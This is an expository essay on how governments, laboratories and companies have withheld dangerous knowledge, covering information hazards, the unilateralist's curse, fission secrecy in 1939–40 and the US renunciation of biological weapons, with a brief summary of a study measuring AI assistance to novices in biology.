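# How organizations have held dangerous knowledge without using it

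## What does it mean to hold dangerous knowledge without using it?

Governments, laboratories and companies sometimes learn how to do something dangerous and choose not to use that knowledge. They keep the finding secret, leave the device unbuilt, build it and lock it away, or pause the research. The best-known cases come from nuclear weapons. Microbiologists, cryptographers, government agencies that collect software flaws and, in recent years, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have faced much the same choice.

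Organizations hold back from dangerous technologies more often than it appears. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas lists dozens of technologies that their sponsors delayed, dropped or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb never got past the design stage. States considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Their motives were mixed, so an unbuilt weapon is weak evidence of moral restraint. Some governments worried about risk, treaties or public opinion, while others thought a project too expensive or unlikely to work, or lost it to infighting.

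### Knowledge, capability and use

People can know how something works and still be some way from being able to make it. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked three young physicists who knew little about such weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, but they had only a design. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what else a country needs: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, a great deal of money, and somewhere to test.

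Capability is the practical ability to do something, and it takes people, materials and equipment as well as information. Use means applying a capability for its main purpose, whether openly, secretly or only inside the organization. An intelligence agency that enters a foreign computer through a flaw is using that flaw, even if it has told nobody about it.

Part of the gap between knowledge and capability is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and do not fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who add that people cannot effectively pass on such knowledge by impersonal means such as documents. Carrigan gives the example of Iran's centrifuge programme, whose engineers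 had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their centrifuges tore themselves apart. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions per minute or more.

Dennis tells a similar story about Livermore itself, which opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. Its first two tests failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. The newcomers were also trying out new materials and designs, so their lack of practice may not be the only reason the tests failed. But the Soviet Union, which had stolen plans from Los Alamos, still needed four years to build its own bomb, slightly longer than the original project took. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit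 knowledge probably won't stop a determined programme, but it makes the programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures.

The delay can also shrink. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands"; laboratories now buy a machine for it. AI models might have a comparable effect by coaching beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and half had the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four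 of the five separate tasks, and the pooled estimate of the benefit was about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and newer models are considerably stronger. The result therefore shows little more than that hands-on skill was a real barrier in the summer of 2025.

### Four kinds of restraint

Not publishing, not building, not using and pausing research are separate decisions, and an organization can take one of them without the others.

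In 1939 and 1940, physicists who kept results about nuclear fission secret also pressed for a bomb and worked on it. One was Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the reaction, so a chain reaction and an enormous explosion might be possible. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, he first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project.

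Organizations can also build a weapon without using it. The American stockpile grew from around 1,000 bombs in 1953 to some 18,000 weapons in 1961 (Wellerstein 2012, *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*). Yet fifty years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no one had used atomic bombs against people again (Goldberg 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*). Deterrence could be called a use, and it helps explain why states keep bombs they never fire, but "not using" a weapon here means not setting it off against an enemy.

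Withholding means keeping a result or product from outsiders while retaining it and perhaps using it. Renunciation goes further, because the holder formally decides to give up a capability and usually destroys the stocks. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s but kept its nuclear energy and enrichment programmes, so much of the relevant skill stayed in the country.

A moratorium is a temporary stop to a kind of research, voluntary or imposed. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They held that discussion at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. During the moratorium they stopped producing new results but continued to discuss existing ones openly, roughly the reverse of a secret weapons laboratory, which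 keeps producing results and conceals them.

Publication also comes in degrees. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, sets out a scale that runs from an idea through a concept paper, an outline of the program, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. The further along the scale a developer publishes, the less skill an outsider needs. The last step may matter most. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) uses telephone fraud to explain what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls "technique propagation". A few specialists who learn to cheat coin-operated telephones do little harm, but if one specialist writes a program that lets anybody with a mobile phone call for free, the telephone company has a serious problem.

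### Information hazards and the means of containing them

Organizations usually stay silent because the truth might do damage. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in an idea alone. A well-prepared team that learns fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the details, and after a successful test every rival knows that such a bomb is possible. Even long-published facts can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard if someone points out which of them would be most useful to an attacker.

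Secrecy is awkward because a visible effort to hide something can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. In many cases, he thinks the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since the information does more good than harm and ignorance has dangers of its own. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both harmless and harmful uses. He also cites a warning from Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote on secrecy and national security, that insiders often owe their status to their access to secrets, so outsiders have reason to doubt them when they insist that publication would be dangerous.

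An organization that decides to keep knowledge secret can compartmentalize it, giving each person only the information their task requires. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, became the model for this practice. According to the Nuclear Museum, its workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. These restrictions slowed the science. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wanted a weekly colloquium where researchers could talk freely, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, complained that they discussed too much. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that the two men agreed to admit scientists and exclude technicians. Two scientists at Los Alamos still spied for the Soviet Union, each unaware of the other.

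An organization can separate custody of a dangerous item, meaning physical or legal control of it, from the authority to use it. After 1946, American law gave peacetime custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, so the officers who would have dropped the bombs did not hold them. The President could order the weapons transferred to the armed forces, but in early 1953 the commission still had all but a few dozen of the roughly 1,000 bombs. The separation was already weakening by then, because non-nuclear parts had been going to overseas bases in military custody since August 1950. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* traces this change. Custody also works better for objects than for information, since a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

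None of these measures helps if an outsider makes the same discovery. The time until that happens, called rediscovery time, limits how long even a perfectly loyal organization can keep a secret. Software flaws are among the few secrets for which researchers have estimated it. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) reported that flaws unknown to the software's maker survived for 6.9 years on average, and that others found about 5.7% of them per year. At a constant rate, a secret flaw would have about a 25% chance of rediscovery within five years and 44% within ten. Herr and Ablon caution that the percentage depends heavily on the interval examined. Discoveries can also cluster. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) notes that Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish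 security firm found it within days of each other.

### The unilateralist's curse

When others rediscover a dangerous result, more people hold it, and the risk of release grows even if all of them mean well. Suppose that five laboratories have the same result, that releasing it would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The result stays secret only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one laboratory releases it is therefore about 41%. With ten laboratories that chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%.

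When any one of several holders can act alone, the most optimistic holder decides for all. Bostrom and his co-authors named this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N agents consider an initiative whose true value, V\*, is unknown to them. Each agent estimates the value as V\* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors and V\* is negative, a given agent acts wrongly with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), and at least one of the N does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, p is about 16%, and with four agents the probability of a mistaken release is about 50%.

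The model assumes the errors are independent. Real experts read the same papers and may consult the same advisers, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all five laboratories always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 10%, the same as for a single laboratory.

Deciding by majority changes the chance of a wrongful release far more. If five laboratories each have a 10% error rate, at least three must err together, and the chance of that is below 1% when their judgements are independent. Here, however, correlation increases the risk, because a vote can correct individual mistakes but not a shared one.

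| How the five judgements relate | Any one can release | Majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Identical in half of all cases, otherwise independent | 25% | 5% |
| Always identical | 10% | 10% |

Requiring unanimity would guard best against wrongful release, but it creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because any one laboratory can block a release that would do good. If each of five laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing such a release, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it.

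Agents who cannot confer can instead reason that their own choice matters only if all the others have held back, and treat that restraint as evidence against acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works through a case in which this reasoning stops an agent whose own information favours going ahead. In an earlier example by Bostrom and colleagues, agents should act only if they estimate the value of acting at above 0.54 when there are two of them, and above 1 when there are four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice. The method also typically requires an estimate of how many others hold the knowledge, which is hard to make when all of them are keeping quiet.

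Researchers disagree about how much the curse matters outside the model. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, historically, people who acted against the consensus have often done good. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the record is unclear and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) takes a middle position that seems about right. It argues that negotiations, regulators and product trials already catch many over-optimistic judgements, so the curse is most dangerous in rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies,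 where such checks are missing.

An organization that thought a technology too dangerous may never have acquired it, so a poll of those able to release it could leave out some of the most cautious judges. The agents in the model also care only about the common good, whereas real holders may gain money, prestige or military advantage from going ahead.

### Questions to put to each case

The cases differ in nearly everything else, and a few chosen examples cannot prove much, but the same questions apply to all of them.

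- What did the organization hold: an idea, a full design, a finished device, or people with the skill to make one?
- From whom did it hold it? A rival state with its own laboratories is a harder audience to keep in the dark than the general public.
- How valuable was use to the holder? It costs little to give up a weapon that the generals never wanted.
- Who else could find the same thing, and how soon?
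- Who could check that the holder was doing what it promised?
- How long did the restraint last?
- What ended it, if anything has?

Whether an organization publishes dangerous knowledge and whether it uses that knowledge are separate questions, as the hydrogen bomb shows. Until the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew the bomb's mechanism, and each had decided not to divulge it. They gave up little by staying silent, since they kept the weapons. The secrecy ended in 1979, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. The staff accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build hydrogen bombs, but judged that breaking the secrecy around nuclear policy was worth the risk.

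## Why did fission secrecy fail in 1939 and succeed in 1940?

Physicists tried twice to keep their work on nuclear fission out of print. The first attempt, in the spring of 1939, failed within about three weeks because a leading French laboratory would not join. The second began in the United States a year later and lasted until after the war. The rules were much the same both times, so the outcomes must have differed mostly because of who needed to agree and what was happening around them.

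### Why the neutron count mattered

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, after a neutron strikes it. The split releases energy and a few neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, the process can sustain itself as a chain reaction. Let ν be the average number of neutrons released per fission, and p the fraction of them that cause another fission. Each fission then leads to k = νp more. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. At k = 2, the number of fissions doubles every round, and about eighty doublings would split the atoms in nearly a kilogram of uranium.

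Many neutrons never cause a fission because they escape through the surface, impurities absorb them, or the uranium absorbs them without splitting. For a chain reaction to grow, more than half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission if ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, were 2, but only about 29% if it were 3.5. In January 1939 nobody knew ν, and a physicist who measured it could judge whether reactors and bombs were worth a government's money.

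### Szilard's scheme

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which reconstructs the episode from letters, telegrams and interviews, describes how he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work (and it wouldn't have with the elements he then had in mind), suspected that he wanted to make money, and considered secrecy alien to science. By the end of 1938 Szilard had nearly given up. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, then cabled a month later, after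 learning of fission, to tell it to ignore the request.

By then he was in New York, where he took his fears to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is hardly remote when the outcome might kill you. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's later remark that the two rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about how to act as war approached.

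On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission work in Paris. He warned that fission might release neutrons, that this could lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. But he added that nothing was settled and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

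The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them the next day to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait.

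When the French paper reached New York, Fermi felt there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if Columbia stayed silent, since Columbia could read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read Columbia's. That was optimistic, because the French could do the experiments themselves. Unable to agree, the two men left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

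While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Halban's, drafted a telegram, which Weisskopf signed. They proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, so that they could prove who had been first, but that the journals delay printing until it was certain that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results as manuscripts.

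The proposal won surprisingly wide support. Weart reports that the prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed to back it, and that the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers. John Tate also joined, and as editor of the *Physical Review* he saw nearly every important American physics paper. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he agreed too, which left only the French outside the agreement.

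### Joliot's refusal

Joliot discussed the telegram at length with Halban and Kowarski. Their later recollections, which Weart collected, include five reasons for turning it down:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy in principle.
- If the French held back and others published, the others would get the credit.
- The French wanted to develop industrial nuclear power, and they might have trouble raising money for it if they were not the first to publish.
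- They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, its only backers were two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.
- They thought the secret was already out. Science Service, an American news agency, had reported on 24 February that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium, and copies of private manuscripts would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

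The news report had misled them. The Carnegie physicists had seen delayed neutrons, which emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable and added that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied the same day that he favored publishing now. The mistake was probably not his main reason, since he did not change his mind when Szilard corrected it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's August 1945 history of the bomb project, gives only a version of the last reason, that Joliot refused "apparently" because the *Physical Review* had printed one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined.

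More explanation would not have removed Joliot's other four reasons for refusing. He had no way to check that other laboratories were keeping quiet, and he stood to lose credit and funding if they were not. He also thought that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, which was a reasonable view in early 1939, when physicists imagined a bomb as tons of natural uranium. His refusal resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that he also had a stake in publishing first.

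On 7 April the French sent *Nature* a second paper, which estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its own papers. By Szilard's account, a misunderstanding contributed to that decision. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had told the physicist about them under a pledge of secrecy.

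*Nature* printed the French estimate on 22 April. It was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was, and governments began to act within days. Badash and colleagues report that Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which convened a conference on 29 April that decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. They also report that two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson alerted the government, and by 26 April a minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain Belgian uranium.

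Weart judges that Szilard and his friends came "within an inch of success". That seems generous. German chemists had discovered fission, and in June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, who worked at a Berlin institute, published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would explode with great violence. The idea of a bomb was also public. Badash and colleagues found it in newspapers and popular magazines throughout the year, and at a public meeting in April Bohr discussed an explosion that could wreck the area for miles around a laboratory. The physicists could still have hidden how many neutrons fission releases, and they may have underrated their chances of doing so. Joliot and Fermi both assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing to measure these neutrons, but according to Weart only their own two groups were doing such experiments. Silence might have delayed other groups by some months,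 but hardly by years.

In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, at Birmingham, also hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He published it once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would manage to separate enough of the rare form that splits easily. Within a year he had changed his mind about separation.

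### How American physicists closed the journals in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the United States and other neutral countries, publication went on almost as before. That autumn President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard urged the committee to arrange some form of secrecy and suggested paying young physicists to make up for the papers they could not publish. The committee did very little. At its meeting in late April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

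Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations for a reactor made of uranium and carbon, and asked the editor not to print it yet. The paper concluded that the reactor would probably work. By his own account, he meant to publish the paper unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

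Fermi and Anderson got a more valuable result that spring. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium nuclei. A good moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. Fermi and Anderson measured carbon, the most practical candidate, and found that it absorbed hardly any. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But this time Pegram sided with Szilard and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

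In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on the common form of uranium, U-238, which does not readily sustain a chain reaction. Turner predicted that U-238 inside a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn, in steps, into a new element that would split easily. That element is plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner agreed to delay publication. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work with bombs, but physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

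Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a friend of Szilard's, turned these private requests into a system. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and proposed a censorship committee within its research council. Weart places this around the beginning of June 1940, while the Smyth Report dates the proposal to a meeting in April and the committee to a little later that spring. Breit may have raised the idea in April and written to editors only in June, but neither source confirms this. If the April date is right, the Berkeley letter appeared after Breit had proposed censorship but before it took effect.

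Breit chaired the subcommittee on uranium. When journal editors were unsure about a paper, they sent it to him, and he usually circulated it by mail to the other members, who included Pegram, Briggs and the physicist Eugene Wigner. The subcommittee released harmless papers and held back sensitive ones, which a limited number of researchers could still read. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be printed with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. He had no legal power over anyone, but Weart writes that within a few weeks he had brought all American publication on fission under control.

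At least some of the physicists who were promised later credit received it. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) traces two papers on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues submitted in January and March 1941. Tate held them for five years. In March 1946 he listed 18 withheld items on nuclear physics and asked the president of the American Physical Society whether to publish them. The president agreed but wanted to check in every possible way first because of the "spy scare hysteria" of the time. The plutonium papers appeared in April, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1951.

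Breit's rules were close to the ones Joliot had turned down: a paper would be submitted to establish its date, circulated privately, and printed later. Better design therefore cannot explain much of the difference. The most obvious change was the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. He wrote while German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army. Breit also needed fewer people to agree. The British and French had already stopped publishing, so he had to persuade only American editors and laboratories, and a single journal handled most of the papers. He wrote to them as a member of a national academy, whereas Szilard had been a visitor without a job. Later, so many physicists had joined war research that the committee received few fission papers to censor.

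Secrecy also came in time to protect the results that led most directly to a weapon. The early discoveries were in print by mid-1940, but these later results were only just emerging. They included the carbon measurement, Turner's prediction, and a calculation by Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain that spring, which showed that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare form of uranium, U-235. None of these was published at the time.

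### Did the carbon secret mislead Germany?

Weart suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if one of these secrets, Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption, had been published. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) tests the story behind this claim against German reports and modern simulations. The figures below show how strongly pure carbon absorbs slow neutrons, in millibarns, a unit for the probability of a nuclear reaction. Lower absorption is better for a reactor, and one German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 millibarns.

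| Source of the figure | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| American bomb project, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

Fermi's 1940 value for carbon's neutron absorption was close to the truth, but almost certainly by accident. He used impure commercial graphite and made errors that happened to offset the impurities. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, their result was less accurate. Bothe's value was too high partly because he used an incorrect figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which the Americans also used, and partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite to measure the impurities in the ash, but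 neither could account for the boron that had escaped during burning.

The Germans found the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle measured it at Göttingen in the spring of 1941. Bothe apparently never learned of the result directly, perhaps because the army was distributing reports only to those it thought needed them. In a review completed in February 1942, the army recognized that Bothe's sample had contained boron, but it still rejected carbon because it considered a purer grade practically impossible to produce.

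That was nearly true for Germany. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and German imports of American coke had ended in January 1940. The German graphite contained impurities equivalent to about 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American grades. Even the Americans had little margin until the winter of 1941–42, when they found an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company. A test with graphite made from it reached k = 0.995 in May 1942, just short of a chain reaction.

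If a value of 3.0 had been published, Bothe might have suspected his graphite sooner, perhaps by a year or so. But Germany would still have lacked the coke, and by early 1942 the army was losing interest in anything that would not help in the current war. Weart's claim is therefore probably too strong for Germany. He also notes that Soviet and British physicists neglected carbon at first. The secret may have mattered more for them, but Park and colleagues examined only the American and German work.

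### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, inferred from American secrecy that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon. He had noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had stopped appearing in foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build a weapon too. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project.

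Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck. Such a result would normally have brought a string of replies, but none came from America. The physicist Herbert York, quoted by the bookseller Ptak, said the Soviet scientist Igor Golovin told him that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

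It is easy to give Flerov's letter too much weight, because Soviet scientists had been asking their government for support since 1939. In February 1941 the physicist Victor Maslov made what the archive's summary calls a final attempt to interest the defence commissar (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The Soviets inferred from the missing articles that a rival was at work, which they could not have learned from physics alone. American physicists had made the same kind of inference in late 1939, when they noticed that German articles on fission had become scarce.

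Breit probably could not have avoided this. His committee let harmless papers through, which should have provided some cover, but a journal cannot look normal for long when most of its contributors have moved to secret laboratories.

After the atomic bombings of Japan, a small group showed how much outsiders could work out from the open record. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, four of them graduate students, who had spent the war on radar and had never worked on the bomb. In the autumn of 1945 they gave one another seminars based on prewar papers and the Smyth Report, then wrote them up as a book. One chapter explained how to estimate a critical mass. It also described implosion, which the Smyth Report had left out. The Nagasaki bomb used this method, in which a symmetrical inward explosion squeezes the core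 until a chain reaction can run away.

An official accused the group of having seen secret reports. Its leader, William Stephens, answered that the word "implosion" was in the dictionary and that a figure for plutonium production had come from Bohr by way of the *New York Times*. Norris Bradbury, then the director of Los Alamos, saw that the government could not ask for precise deletions without confirming which guesses were right, so he recommended making no comment. General Groves insisted that the group drop the section on bomb design, and it agreed. The book came out in late 1948 and attracted almost no notice. The government kept implosion classified until 1951, by which time the Soviet Union had mastered it.

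The exercise shows less than the physicists who did it hoped. They knew that the bomb worked, which nobody had known in 1940, and they had an official history to start from. William Parsons, a naval officer who had helped to develop the bomb, also suspected that they had picked up hints from former Los Alamos physicists. And they reconstructed only a principle and didn't build anything. But it took them only a few months, so the idea behind the most closely guarded part of the design was not much of a barrier to trained physicists once the government had published the rest.

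### Secrecy for the sake of a bomb

The physicists who kept quiet in 1940 hid their knowledge from Germany as far as they could, but few of the people who organized the secrecy wanted to leave the bomb unbuilt. Szilard feared that Germany would build one first, and he lobbied for American money as well as secrecy. The Smyth Report records that on 15 May 1940, while Fermi's carbon figure stayed out of the journals, the economist Alexander Sachs described the result in a letter to Roosevelt's aide to seek more support. That November, Columbia received a $40,000 contract to continue the work. Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite. By then the Manhattan Project was taking over, and it compartmentalized information more strictly, though spies were soon working inside it. Turner's unpublished idea led to the bomb that destroyed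 Nagasaki.

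## Why did the United States give up biological weapons, and did the order hold?

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare, and he asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks of biological weapons. The Army destroyed them over the next three years. But officers at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept about eleven grams of a lethal toxin, and the agency's leaders did not learn of it until 1975.

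### The programme in 1969

The Army had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. It did research at Fort Detrick in Maryland and had a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) uses declassified papers to describe part of the stockpile, which included 220 pounds of anthrax, 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, and a few hundred pounds of another toxin meant to make people ill rather than kill them. Research and development cost around $20 million a year. The Army had also sprayed the bacteria that cause Q fever over vaccinated soldiers who had volunteered, and staged mock attacks with simulated agents in the New York subway and at Washington's airport.

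*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret report written for Nixon's advisers, acknowledged that the United States had run a chemical warfare programme since the First World War and a biological one since the Second without a fully developed national policy on either.

### How the review went against the weapons

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird set the decision in motion on 30 April 1969, when he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a study by the National Security Council, where the president and his senior officials discuss foreign and military policy. Laird said he wanted the study because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow. Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May he ordered the review in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). The review was to cover the threat from other countries' weapons,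 the usefulness of the American ones, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, it was also to cover how the programmes affected relations with allies.

Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, also gave him studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited use. The president's science advisers reached a similar view over the summer. They recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the stockpile and never build another.

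An interdepartmental group's finished report went to the National Security Council on 10 November. It covered whether the country should keep lethal biological weapons, whether it should keep incapacitating ones, and whether research should cover both offence and defence or defence alone. Laird wanted research for defence only, plus enough work to guard against a technological surprise. According to Wampler's summary of a 17 November memorandum, a State Department official advised the Secretary of State to support Laird. The council was due to discuss the report on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, less than seven months after Laird's request.

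### Why Nixon agreed

The usual explanation is that Nixon gave up very little, because biological weapons were not very useful. A commander who uses germs has to wait for people to fall ill and cannot be sure where the wind will carry the germs. The United States could also threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

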